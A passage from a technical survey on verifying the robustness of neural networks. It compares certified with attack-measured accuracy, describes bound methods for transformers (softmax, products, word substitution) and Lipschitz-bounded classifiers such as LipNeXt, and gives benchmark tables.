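| TinyImageNet ResNet | 200 | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 200 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |

The combined method left 13 problems undecided on TinyImageNet and 37 on CIFAR-100, compared with 22 and 49 for β-CROWN. Earlier cutting planes had failed on these networks, so this is a real improvement, but 18.5 percent of the CIFAR-100 problems are still undecided.

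Such comparisons are reliable only within one paper. Zhou and colleagues reported 54.5 percent certified accuracy for BICCOS on CNN-B-Adv, but *Clip-and-Verify* reran BICCOS and reported 51.0 percent. Its own method reached 51.5 percent, which is higher than the rerun but lower than the BICCOS figure published a year earlier.

### Does the gap grow with the network?

These tables cannot isolate the effect of size, because the networks also differ in data and training. The two CNN-B networks share a design, yet BICCOS left a gap of 10.5 points on one and 1.5 on the other. Those two gaps differ by more than the gaps of most of the small networks differ from that of the TinyImageNet ResNet.

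The best comparison is still the one between standard and wide networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Widening more than doubled the undecided share at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 but did not change the much smaller share at 8/255. Two widths per dataset are too few to show how the undecided share grows with width.

For a fixed network, a larger radius makes more neurons unstable. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this typically makes branch and bound less effective. The competition networks do not show this effect because their designer trained each one for the radius at which it was tested.

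### The best network of each kind

The undecided share measures how well a verifier handles a given network. Someone who can choose the network may care more about the "record gap", which is the best attack-measured accuracy of any network minus the best certified accuracy of any network, on the same dataset and at the same radius and norm.

All figures in this part measure the size of a perturbation by the max-norm, which limits the change to each pixel. Certificates for Euclidean distance, such as those of Chiu and colleagues, cover differently shaped sets of images, so their accuracies cannot be compared with the ones here. Figures for different radii cannot be compared with each other either.

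Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026) and De Palma both used a seven-layer convolutional network. The table combines the highest figures from their experiments with those for the seven-layer networks in the 2026 competition. ImageNet64 is a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with each image reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

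| Dataset and radius | Best attack-measured accuracy | Best certified accuracy | Record gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.6% | 94.0% | 0.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.6% | 66.0% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.5% | 35.8% | 6.6 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.2% | 28.4% | 5.8 points |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.3% | 14.1% | 11.2 points |

The gap has almost closed on MNIST, but on ImageNet64 certified accuracy is just over half the best accuracy under attack, even though the radius is the smallest used for colour images.

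When networks of other designs are included, the highest certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison is SortNet's 40.4 percent. SortNet is built so that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the top score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, no perturbation of size ε can change the answer, so a proof needs only one run of the network. SortNet did worse than Melis and colleagues' ReLU network at 2/255, where it reached 56.9 percent against 65.1 percent, and on TinyImageNet, where it was 10 points behind.

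The attack-measured record is much higher than the figures in the table. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for accuracy under attack, already listed CIFAR-10 networks above 70 percent at 8/255 in 2024. These networks are far larger than a seven-layer network. The gap between the attack-measured record and SortNet's 40.4 percent is therefore 30 points or more. For ImageNet, RobustBench ranks networks on full-size images at 4/255, so those results cannot be compared directly with certified results on ImageNet64 at 1/255.

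Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved more at a perturbation radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues list 56.0 percent for plain IBP training and 65.1 percent for their own method. At 8/255, all the ReLU networks in their comparison score between 35.2 and 35.9 percent, including the one trained with plain IBP, which dates from 2018. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

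### Closing the gap by training

Either gap can shrink without any improvement in verifiers. De Palma trained "teacher" networks on attacked images, then trained "students" of the same architecture to imitate the teachers' internal features while keeping their IBP bounds narrow. The same verifier checked both, with up to 600 seconds per image. The teachers' certified accuracy comes from the first 500 test images and the other figures from whole test sets, so the table shows an exact gap only for the students. The students' figures are averages over six training runs.

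| Dataset and radius | Teacher, under attack | Teacher, certified | Student, under attack | Student, certified | Student's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.3% | 1.2% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.6% | 0.0% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 1.4 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.2% | 17.4% | 32.3% | 27.6% | 4.7 points |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.3% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 4.2 points |

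At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy under attack fell by less than three points, while its certified accuracy rose from almost zero to 64.4 percent. The students also became less accurate on unaltered images. At 8/255, that accuracy fell from 78.2 to 55.2 percent, so the network with the smallest gap in the table misclassifies nearly half of unaltered images.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the network is trained, so the same architecture and verifier can produce a small gap or a very large one. In Melis and colleagues' method, a single parameter sets the weight of the IBP bound relative to the imitation of the teacher. As they reduced it on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. According to Mao and colleagues, this happens because IBP training tightens a network's bounds, while training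 on attacked images alone barely does.

Measurements of progress in verifiers should therefore use the same networks throughout. If the goal is instead to measure whether people can build useful networks with proofs, the training should be free to change, but ordinary accuracy has to be reported alongside V and A.

### Filtered test sets and the floor at zero

The gap also depends on the choice of test images. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can prove robust. If such images made up half of an unfiltered set, including them would raise V from 62.5 to 81.25 percent and A from 84 to 92 percent. The gap would fall from 21.5 to 10.75 points with the same network and verifier.

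The transformer benchmark also removes images that an attack can break, so attack-measured robustness, A, is 100 percent by construction. *Clip-and-Verify* proved 61 percent of the remaining problems, which leaves a gap of 39 points, while β-CROWN proved 59 percent. These results allow a fair comparison between the two verifiers, but the gap can't be compared with one measured on unfiltered images.

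A more serious problem for large networks is that V cannot fall below zero, the value De Palma's teachers reached on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Suppose a verifier needs a positive lower bound on the margin, and a new method improves the bound from -1,000 to -0.01 on every image. V would still be zero despite this large improvement. The gap would equal A, so a network that became more robust to attacks would appear further from verification.

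Measuring V near zero also takes more images than researchers have usually tested. Melis and colleagues report their teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero because the verifier verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a certified accuracy as high as 26 percent. De Palma's TinyImageNet teacher, trained in a similar way, had a certified accuracy of 17.4 percent on 500 images.

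### Dividing one radius by another

An alternative is to let the radius vary. For one correctly classified image, let r_V be the largest radius that the verifier can prove and r_A the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds. The distance to the nearest misclassified image lies between them. The radius ratio is

ρ = r_V / r_A,

which lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when proof and attack meet.

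Suppose that for one image the verifier succeeds up to a radius of 2/255 and the attack succeeds from 6/255, so ρ is one third. The image then counts as proved at a test radius of 1/255, undecided at 4/255 and broken at 8/255. The undecided share at a radius ε is the share of images for which r_V < ε < r_A. This share is zero at ε = 0, where the input cannot change, and returns to zero once the attack breaks every image. Unlike ρ, the gap therefore depends heavily on the chosen radius.

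The ratio can also measure progress when V is zero. If a better verifier raises r_V from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the ratio increases tenfold, although V at 2/255 stays at zero. For IBP on a linear network, with a perfect attack, the ratio equals the bound tightness. Measured ratios could therefore test whether bounds loosen with width and depth in trained networks, as theory predicts.

Few such measurements exist. Salman and colleagues' small experiments with the best triangle relaxation, described earlier, imply ratios of 0.2 to 0.67 on digit classifiers and 0.5 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes how to measure the numerator on a larger network, a ResNet-18 trained with bounds for a radius of 8/255. It tests each CIFAR-10 image at 14 radii from 0 to 16/255 and records the largest one certified.

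That grid would not work for a network trained without bounds. Its smallest step is 1/255, so any smaller certified radius would count as zero, and results would again pile up at the floor. Searching over radii that halve repeatedly from 1/255 avoids this. About 20 halvings reach a millionth of that value, and because a proof at one radius covers all smaller ones, a binary search needs only about five verifier runs per image.

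When the ratio is very small, the certified radius can be too small to matter in practice. An ordinary image file stores each pixel in steps of 1/255, so a box with a smaller radius contains no other image that the file could store. A proof for that box is a measure of the verifier, but it gives no protection against altered image files. Rounding also makes very small ratios hard to measure. Near 1, 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so if attacks succeed at a radius of around 0.01, the difficulty begins at ratios below 10⁻⁵. With 64-bit numbers, the limit is around 10⁻¹⁴.

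The ratio still depends on the attack and on how the network was trained. A weak attack makes r_A too large and the ratio too small, and training the network for tight bounds raises the ratio even if the verifier is no better. Images that the network misclassifies have no ratio, so papers must report ordinary accuracy separately. Ratios may differ by orders of magnitude between images, so a median is safer than an average, which a few easy images could dominate.

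The undecided share is the simpler measure for small networks on which verifiers already prove many images robust, and published results for it go back several generations of verifiers. The median radius ratio is better for tracking the gap as networks grow, if the dataset, norm, attack and time per image stay the same. Networks trained for tight bounds need a separate series from networks trained only to perform well, because a mixed series could show improvement just by including more networks trained for tight bounds.

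## Tests of verifiers on transformers

Most of the networks compared so far consist of linear layers and ReLUs, where linear bounds are exact except at unstable neurons. Transformers also multiply uncertain quantities together, exponentiate them and divide by them. These operations are nonlinear over any input range, however narrow, so each adds some error to a linear bound.

### One attention layer, step by step

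In an attention layer, each token collects information from the others. The layer first computes three lists of numbers for every token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The match between query i and key j gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of the values:

- score: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of a query
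- weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + ... + exp(sᵢₙ))
- output: oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + ... + aᵢₙvₙ

Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the layer's input, so this first step adds no error. The scores do, because each is a sum of products in which both factors can vary. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, enclose each product xy between two planes. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x - l)(y - m) cannot be negative, and multiplying this out gives the lower plane:

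xy ≥ mx + ly - lm.

The error is exactly (x - l)(y - m), and its maximum is the width of x's range times the width of y's range. If x and y both lie in [-1, 1], the plane is -x - y - 1, which gives -3 at x = y = 1, where the true product is 1. Halving both ranges divides the largest error by four, so the error from these products matters little at very small radii but grows quickly as the radius increases.

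Softmax adds a second error. Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials and the reciprocal of their sum with straight lines, then bound the product with another pair of planes. But exp(sᵢⱼ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and bounding them separately loses some of the dependence between them. The effect is easiest to see with plain intervals. If two tokens have scores in [-1, 1], each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Dividing the numerator's interval by the sum's interval gives an upper bound of 3.7, although no weight can exceed 1.

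The final average multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values, which causes the same kind of error as the scores.

Attention also spreads uncertainty between tokens. Suppose only one token in a 32-token sentence can vary. Each attention head computes 1,024 scores, and in the first layer only the varying token's score with itself multiplies two uncertain quantities. Every token then takes in information from the varying one, so in the second layer all 1,024 scores multiply two uncertain quantities.

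Layer normalization is also a problem because it subtracts the mean from a token's values and divides by their standard deviation, so the verifier needs a lower limit on that deviation. When many of the values could lie on either side of the mean, this limit is close to zero and the quotient can become very large. Shi and colleagues removed the division from their models. On a one-layer classifier of Yelp reviews, this raised the average certified radius from 0.13 to 48 percent of the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer, while accuracy fell only from 91.7 to 91.5 percent. The competition's vision transformers avoid the problem by using batch normalization, but typical language models keep the division.

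### The first transformer verifiers

Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers and tested it on classifiers that label a review as positive or negative. The models had one to three layers, and the sentences had at most 32 words. The researchers varied one word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model) at a time and searched for the largest radius within which they could prove that the answer stayed the same. They found an upper limit on this radius by trying every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recording the distance to the nearest one that changed the answer.

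As in the previous section, the radius ratio is the certified radius divided by this upper limit. The table shows averages for Euclidean distance over ten sentences per dataset. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Layers | Yelp, IBP | Yelp, Shi and colleagues | Ratio | SST, Shi and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 48% | 0.454 | 69% |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 14% | 0.315 | 50% |
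| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 7% | 0.173 | 29% |

The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed with depth, so nearly all of the decline comes from looser bounds. With each extra layer, the IBP radius shrank by a factor of 300 to 1,400, and the radius from linear bounds by a factor of 1.4 to 3.2. The ratios may be somewhat too low, because an attack that could use any embedding, not just those of real words, might have succeeded at a shorter distance.

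Carrying CROWN's coefficients backwards through attention is slow because it requires tracking every pair of positions. The team's method instead carries bounds forward through attention, as functions of the changed word alone, and works backwards everywhere else. On smaller Yelp models, this cut the time from 140 seconds to 26 with almost no change in the average radius (0.946 instead of 0.947). The team still left out BERT, a large pre-trained language model of the time, because they considered it too hard to bound tightly.

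Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, replaced the planes with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron as a central value plus multiples of error terms that it shares with other neurons, so errors can cancel when the network adds neurons. They report average radii 28 times as large as the best earlier method's. This gain must come from other networks or other measures of distance, because even a perfect verifier could not increase the Euclidean radii in the table that much, and could improve the three-layer Yelp result only about 15-fold. The instructions for their program, *DeepT*, include a run on a six-layer transformer and list a GPU with 24 GB of memory as a requirement for reproducing all the experiments.

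### An exact bound for softmax

In May 2026, two papers each reduced one of the errors in attention. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) dealt with softmax. Its method starts once the verifier has a separate interval for each of K scores and must minimize the weighted average c₁a₁ + ... + c_Ka_K, where the numbers c are fixed and the numbers a are the softmax weights.

If one score increases while the others stay fixed, this average either only rises or only falls, so it is smallest when every score is at one end of its interval. That leaves 2ᴷ combinations. The smallest average comes from giving the tokens with the smallest c their highest scores and the rest their lowest, so once the tokens are sorted by c, only the K + 1 possible cut-off points need to be checked.

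For example, suppose three tokens have c equal to 0, 1 and 2, and scores in [-1, 1]. If none, one, two or all three get the high score, starting with the smallest c, the averages are 1, 0.32, 0.60 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.32. For 16 tokens, the method checks 17 candidates instead of 65,536.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can do better using only c and the separate score intervals. Any improvement has to use information that these intervals leave out, such as the fact that two scores cannot both be high at once. The table compares their verifier with plain CROWN on small image classifiers that treat image patches as tokens. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

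| Classifier | Largest pixel change | Certified by CROWN | Certified with exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with further layers | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Grey CIFAR-10, with further layers | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The digit rows count only images that the classifier labels correctly, and the last two rows count all images. The classifiers in the last two rows have a complete transformer block, with a small ReLU network after the attention layer, and the verifier takes the better of the two bounds for each wrong label. The gains are large where softmax was the main source of error and much smaller elsewhere. In a tiny diagnostic case with one row of scores, exact softmax gave a bound 0.048 tighter than the method of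 *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023). A gap of 0.205 remained, mostly because the verifier bounds the values separately from the weights.

The new method proved 15 of 24 small attention problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 12 with a limit of 600 seconds per problem. Their average times were 0.03 and 268 seconds, respectively. On a complete transformer block, the new method is slower than CROWN, taking 1.13 seconds per digit image compared with 0.11. It spends almost all of that time computing the bounds that softmax needs as inputs.

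In a test on artificial problems with 4 to 128 tokens, the certified share fell from 18 percent at 4 tokens to 0.7 percent at 16 and zero at 32 or more. The longer problems were harder mainly because there was less margin to prove. The average margin remaining after the best attack fell from about 0.25 to 0.01, while the average gap between the bound and that attack grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

### Rewriting products as ReLUs

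The other paper from May 2026 deals with the products. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that a second lower plane is just as valid as the one Shi and colleagues chose. For x and y in [-1, 1], the two planes are

A = -x - y - 1 and B = x + y - 1.

The larger of A and B is never more than 1 below the true product, whereas A alone can be 4 below it. But the larger of two planes is not a plane, and keeping both for every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues therefore write the larger as A + ReLU(B - A) and replace the ReLU with a line of slope α, as CROWN does, which gives the single plane (1 - α)A + αB. With α = 0.5, this plane is the constant -1 and its largest error is 2. Verifiers can then choose α as they already do for ReLUs, by a fixed rule or by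 gradient steps.

The team tested both versions on ten sentiment classifiers, with 140 problems each, and searched for the largest change to one word's embedding (the radius) that they could prove harmless. With one layer, the new bounds were hardly better than those of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, in the best cases, the fixed rule certified radii 1.8 times as large and tuning 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT, the largest gain was about 2.7-fold.

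Tuning took 34 to 97 times as long as the original method. On the six-layer SST model, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes, while the fixed rule took 13 seconds. Liu and colleagues used Shi and colleagues' method as their baseline and did not compare against DeepT, so their results do not show whether their certified radii are the largest reported.

They also combined their method with the softmax bounds from 2023 on a three-layer model. At a fixed radius, the softmax bounds improved the certified margin by 1.2 percent on average, tuned products by 0.5 percent, and both together by 1.6 percent. The two improvements nearly add up, but both were small in this test.

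The next table gives the largest transformer in each study. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes and leave out the embeddings.

| Study | Largest network | Weights | Permitted change | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 3 layers, width 256 | 1.6 million | One word's embedding | Average radius 7% of the upper limit on Yelp, 29% on SST | Not reported |
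| Bonaert and colleagues | At least 6 layers | Not reported | Embeddings, or synonyms for every word | Radii 28 times as large as before | Not reported |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | 1 block, width 32 | 8,000 | Every pixel, by 0.02 | 14.0% certified accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | About 1 second per image |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, width 512 | 9.4 million | One word's embedding | Radii up to 3.6 times those of Shi and colleagues' method | 11 to 16 minutes with tuning |

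The six-layer networks were also only slightly more accurate than the one-layer networks, scoring 83.1 percent versus 82.6 percent on SST and 91.4 percent versus 91.2 percent on Yelp. These tasks do not need a deep network, so the tests do not show how bounds behave on a transformer that relies on its depth.

### What a user can type

Most of these language results concern small shifts of word embeddings. Someone typing a message can only choose tokens, and the model represents each token by one fixed list of numbers, so a small ball around a word's embedding may contain no other word. The certificate then covers infinitely many lists of numbers but only one text that anyone could type, and running the model once would have been enough to check that text.

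Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest combining their verifier with methods that draw boxes around groups of meaningful words, such as those in *NLP verification towards a general methodology for certifying robustness* (Casadio et al., 2025). Shifts are a more natural specification for sound and images, whose values really can change by small amounts.

Word substitution is a more realistic model of changes to typed text. A verifier is often unnecessary for a single substitution, because a 32-token sentence with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about a million variants, and a computer can run a small classifier on all of them. Two substitutions give about 5 × 10¹¹ variants. If each of 20 words has four synonyms and any number of the words may be replaced, there are 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, variants.

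A verifier can enclose each word and its synonyms in one region and bound the model's outputs for all the combinations at once. The region also contains many points that correspond to no word. Bonaert and colleagues were the first to certify transformers on long sequences in which every word could change to any of its synonyms. Checking each combination separately would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends certification to edits that change a text's length, which requires careful treatment of each token's position.

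A general safety claim about a language model would have to cover every token sequence up to some length. With a vocabulary V, there are |V|ⁿ sequences of exactly n tokens, and shorter ones add very little to the total. For 32,000 tokens and a length of 20, this gives

32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰.

A computer that checked a trillion sequences per second would need about 10⁷⁸ seconds. At a length of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ sequences.

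There are too many sequences to check each one, but that does not rule out a proof. Each ACAS Xu network also has about 10⁹⁰ possible on-off patterns, yet Katz and colleagues proved the head-on rule because each bound covered a vast number of cases. For text, a region that lets even one token take any value must contain the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Attention multiplies these wide ranges together, so the bounds become very loose. None of the verifiers in the table has proved a property of all sequences up to a given length.

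### Translating a transformer into an automaton

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes verifying a transformer language model by first translating it into a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of model that computer scientists already have methods to analyze. A weighted automaton with r states has one r × r matrix for each token. It computes its output for a text by multiplying a starting list of r numbers by each token's matrix in order, and then by a final list of r numbers.

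The translation covers a transformer with a single attention layer. The first step rewrites attention as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time. The network keeps a running total of the exponentiated scores and a running average of the values, and updates both with each new token. The paper's version divides by the total one time too many, but this is easy to correct, and the corrected recurrence reproduces attention exactly. The recurrence also uses the last token's query from the start, so the last token must be available before the network processes the first.

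The second step builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every ending, each up to θ tokens long. Each entry is the network's output for the beginning and ending joined. If the table has rank r, an automaton with r states matches the network exactly on all texts of up to θ tokens. If the best rank-r approximation of the table has error η, the automaton's output for any such text differs from the network's by at most Cη, where C grows polynomially with θ, the vocabulary size and r. A limit proved for the automaton would hold for the transformer only after allowing for this difference. For longer texts, the guarantee depends on how rarely they occur.

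The table grows exponentially. With 32,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 10⁹ rows and 10¹⁸ entries, which take up roughly 4 exabytes as 32-bit numbers. The method also needs another table of the same size for each token in the vocabulary. Agarwal and colleagues identify this growth as the main obstacle and suggest sampling or approximating the table.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test that uses samples of a model's output to decide whether its distribution is close to that of a known automaton. The test treats the model as a black box, so the number of layers does not matter, but the number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible texts. For texts of up to ten tokens from the same vocabulary, it would need more than 10⁴³ samples. They have not implemented the proposal on a real transformer, and so far it consists of constructions and proofs, some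 only in outline.

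## Large networks trained to be certifiable

A verifier normally starts with a trained network and works out how sensitive it is to changes in its input. The alternative is to limit that sensitivity in advance by keeping a small Lipschitz bound on the network throughout training. Proving local robustness then takes about as long as running the network once, whatever its size. Researchers have done this for an image classifier with two billion parameters, but the approach works much less well for language models.

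### From a margin to a radius

A network has Lipschitz bound K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Kd. Distances in this section are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

Suppose a classifier gives its highest score to one class, and let M be the margin between that score and the next highest. The difference between two scores is the list of scores multiplied by a vector that contains one 1, one -1 and otherwise zeros. That vector has length √2, so if the input moves by δ, the margin shrinks by at most √2·K·‖δ‖. The answer cannot change as long as

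‖δ‖ < M / (√2·K).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. For example, it is 0.35 when K = 1 and the margin is 0.5. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for other measures of distance.

K depends only on the weights, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for every input. Each certificate then requires only the scores from one ordinary forward pass. Unlike α,β-CROWN, the method stores no coefficients or slopes and never splits a problem into cases.

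The simplest way to find K is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. In an ordinary network this product is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Sixteen such pairs would give a bound of about 4 billion.

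Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each has spectral norm 1, as does any product of them. Unlike with IBP, adding width or depth therefore does not loosen the bound on the linear layers.

A small K is useful only if the margins are large enough. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with K = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. To get such radii, designers train with loss functions that reward a margin up to a chosen target. *LiST* (2026) notes that a rigid Lipschitz constraint often limits what a network can express and so keeps it from producing large margins.

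### A classifier with two billion parameters

The largest of these classifiers comes from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Most earlier ones had at most 32 million parameters. A few were much larger, but size alone did not help. On TinyImageNet, an older design with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2 percent of images at a radius of 36/255, while a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certified 32.0 percent.

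One obstacle to larger networks was the computation required to keep the weight matrices orthogonal. An ordinary training step adds a correction to a matrix, which destroys its orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by a small rotation, exp(A), where the transpose of A is -A. Because each step is small, the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + ... approximate exp(A) accurately enough, and an update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. Small errors still build up, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

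A second obstacle was convolution, the standard way to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or -1. Such a filter can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent. The activation function replaces three quarters of the values with their absolute values, which cannot increase any distance, so the whole network has K = 1.

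The table shows the results on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz-bounded classifiers.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy (trained for radius 1) | Certified at 1 | Ordinary accuracy (trained for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
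| BRONet | 86 million | – | – | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | – | – | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt network's certified accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than LiResNet's. At radius 36/255, it beat the best earlier result by only half a point, although it had 23 times as many parameters. The earlier network had trained on additional images from a generative model, while LipNeXt did not use such images on ImageNet.

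These networks are also much less accurate than ordinary ones. A standard ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, classifies roughly 76 percent of ImageNet images correctly.

A Euclidean radius of 1 is a small change to a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size can take one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or shift all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image by about 0.66/255 each, which is less than one step in an ordinary image file. The corners of a max-norm box of radius 1/255 are about 1.5 from its centre, so a certificate of radius 1 does not cover the whole box.

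### What the growth curves support

Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth separately, using 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. The parameter counts in the table are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Parameters | Width (32 layers) | Ordinary | Certified | Layers (width 2,048) | Ordinary | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
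| 128 million | 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each step down the table doubles the number of parameters. Doubling through width raises certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points, and a straight line fitted to the results gives a gain of 1.8 points per doubling. Doubling through depth adds 2.3 points, then 1.5, then 0.7, and the last doubling lowers certified accuracy by 0.1. At one billion parameters, 32 layers did best, with 30.0 percent certified accuracy, compared with 28.6 percent for 8 layers and 28.9 percent for 128.

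Most of the gain from width comes from better ordinary accuracy. The share of correctly classified images that the network could also certify rose only from 57 to 58 percent.

Continuing the line for ten more doublings, to about a trillion parameters, would give a certified accuracy of 48 percent on this task. That figure has little support, because the data cover only four doublings, with one result per size, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The line must also bend eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent. On the full ImageNet task, Hu and colleagues tested only one further doubling, from one to two billion parameters, and it added only 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255.

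Too little training data may also limit the gains. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset, and generated images helped correct it. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. A trillion-parameter classifier might therefore need far more images than ImageNet contains.

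### Why attention has no fixed bound

LipNeXt contains no attention layers. *LipShiFT* (2025), a certified design based on vision transformers, also replaces attention with shifts. Standard attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so its sensitivity grows as the input values get larger, and no single bound K holds for all inputs.

The problem appears in a small example with three tokens, x, a and -a, where each token's query, key and value all equal the token itself. Near x = 0, the first token's output changes (1 + 2a²)/3 times as fast as x. This factor is 67 for a = 10 and about 6,700 for a = 100.

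Several replacements for standard attention do have a bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes one that computes scores from the distance between a query and a key, but its bound depends on sequence length. LipsFormer instead uses the angle between the query and key, and also replaces layer normalization.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) points out that standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound when its inputs are unbounded. Limiting the size of the inputs therefore lets a designer keep attention close to its standard form. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) took this approach with a 145-million-parameter language model in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They measured the size of a token's activations by their root mean square, limited the embeddings to size 1, and removed layer normalization. After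 every training step, they capped how much each weight matrix could stretch its input.

Their attention layers divide the scores by the length of a query, d, instead of √d. The Lipschitz bound of the attention function is then

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)),

where the three norms are the largest sizes of the values, queries and keys. If none exceeds 1, the bound is 1.

Transformers also add each block's output to its input. This can double the bound at every block, even if the block has a bound of 1. Newhouse and colleagues instead used a weighted average of the input (23/24) and the block's output (1/24). The average has a bound of 1 whenever the block does.

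The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the next token of internet text. The cap is the limit on each weight matrix's stretching factor.

| Model | Cap | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
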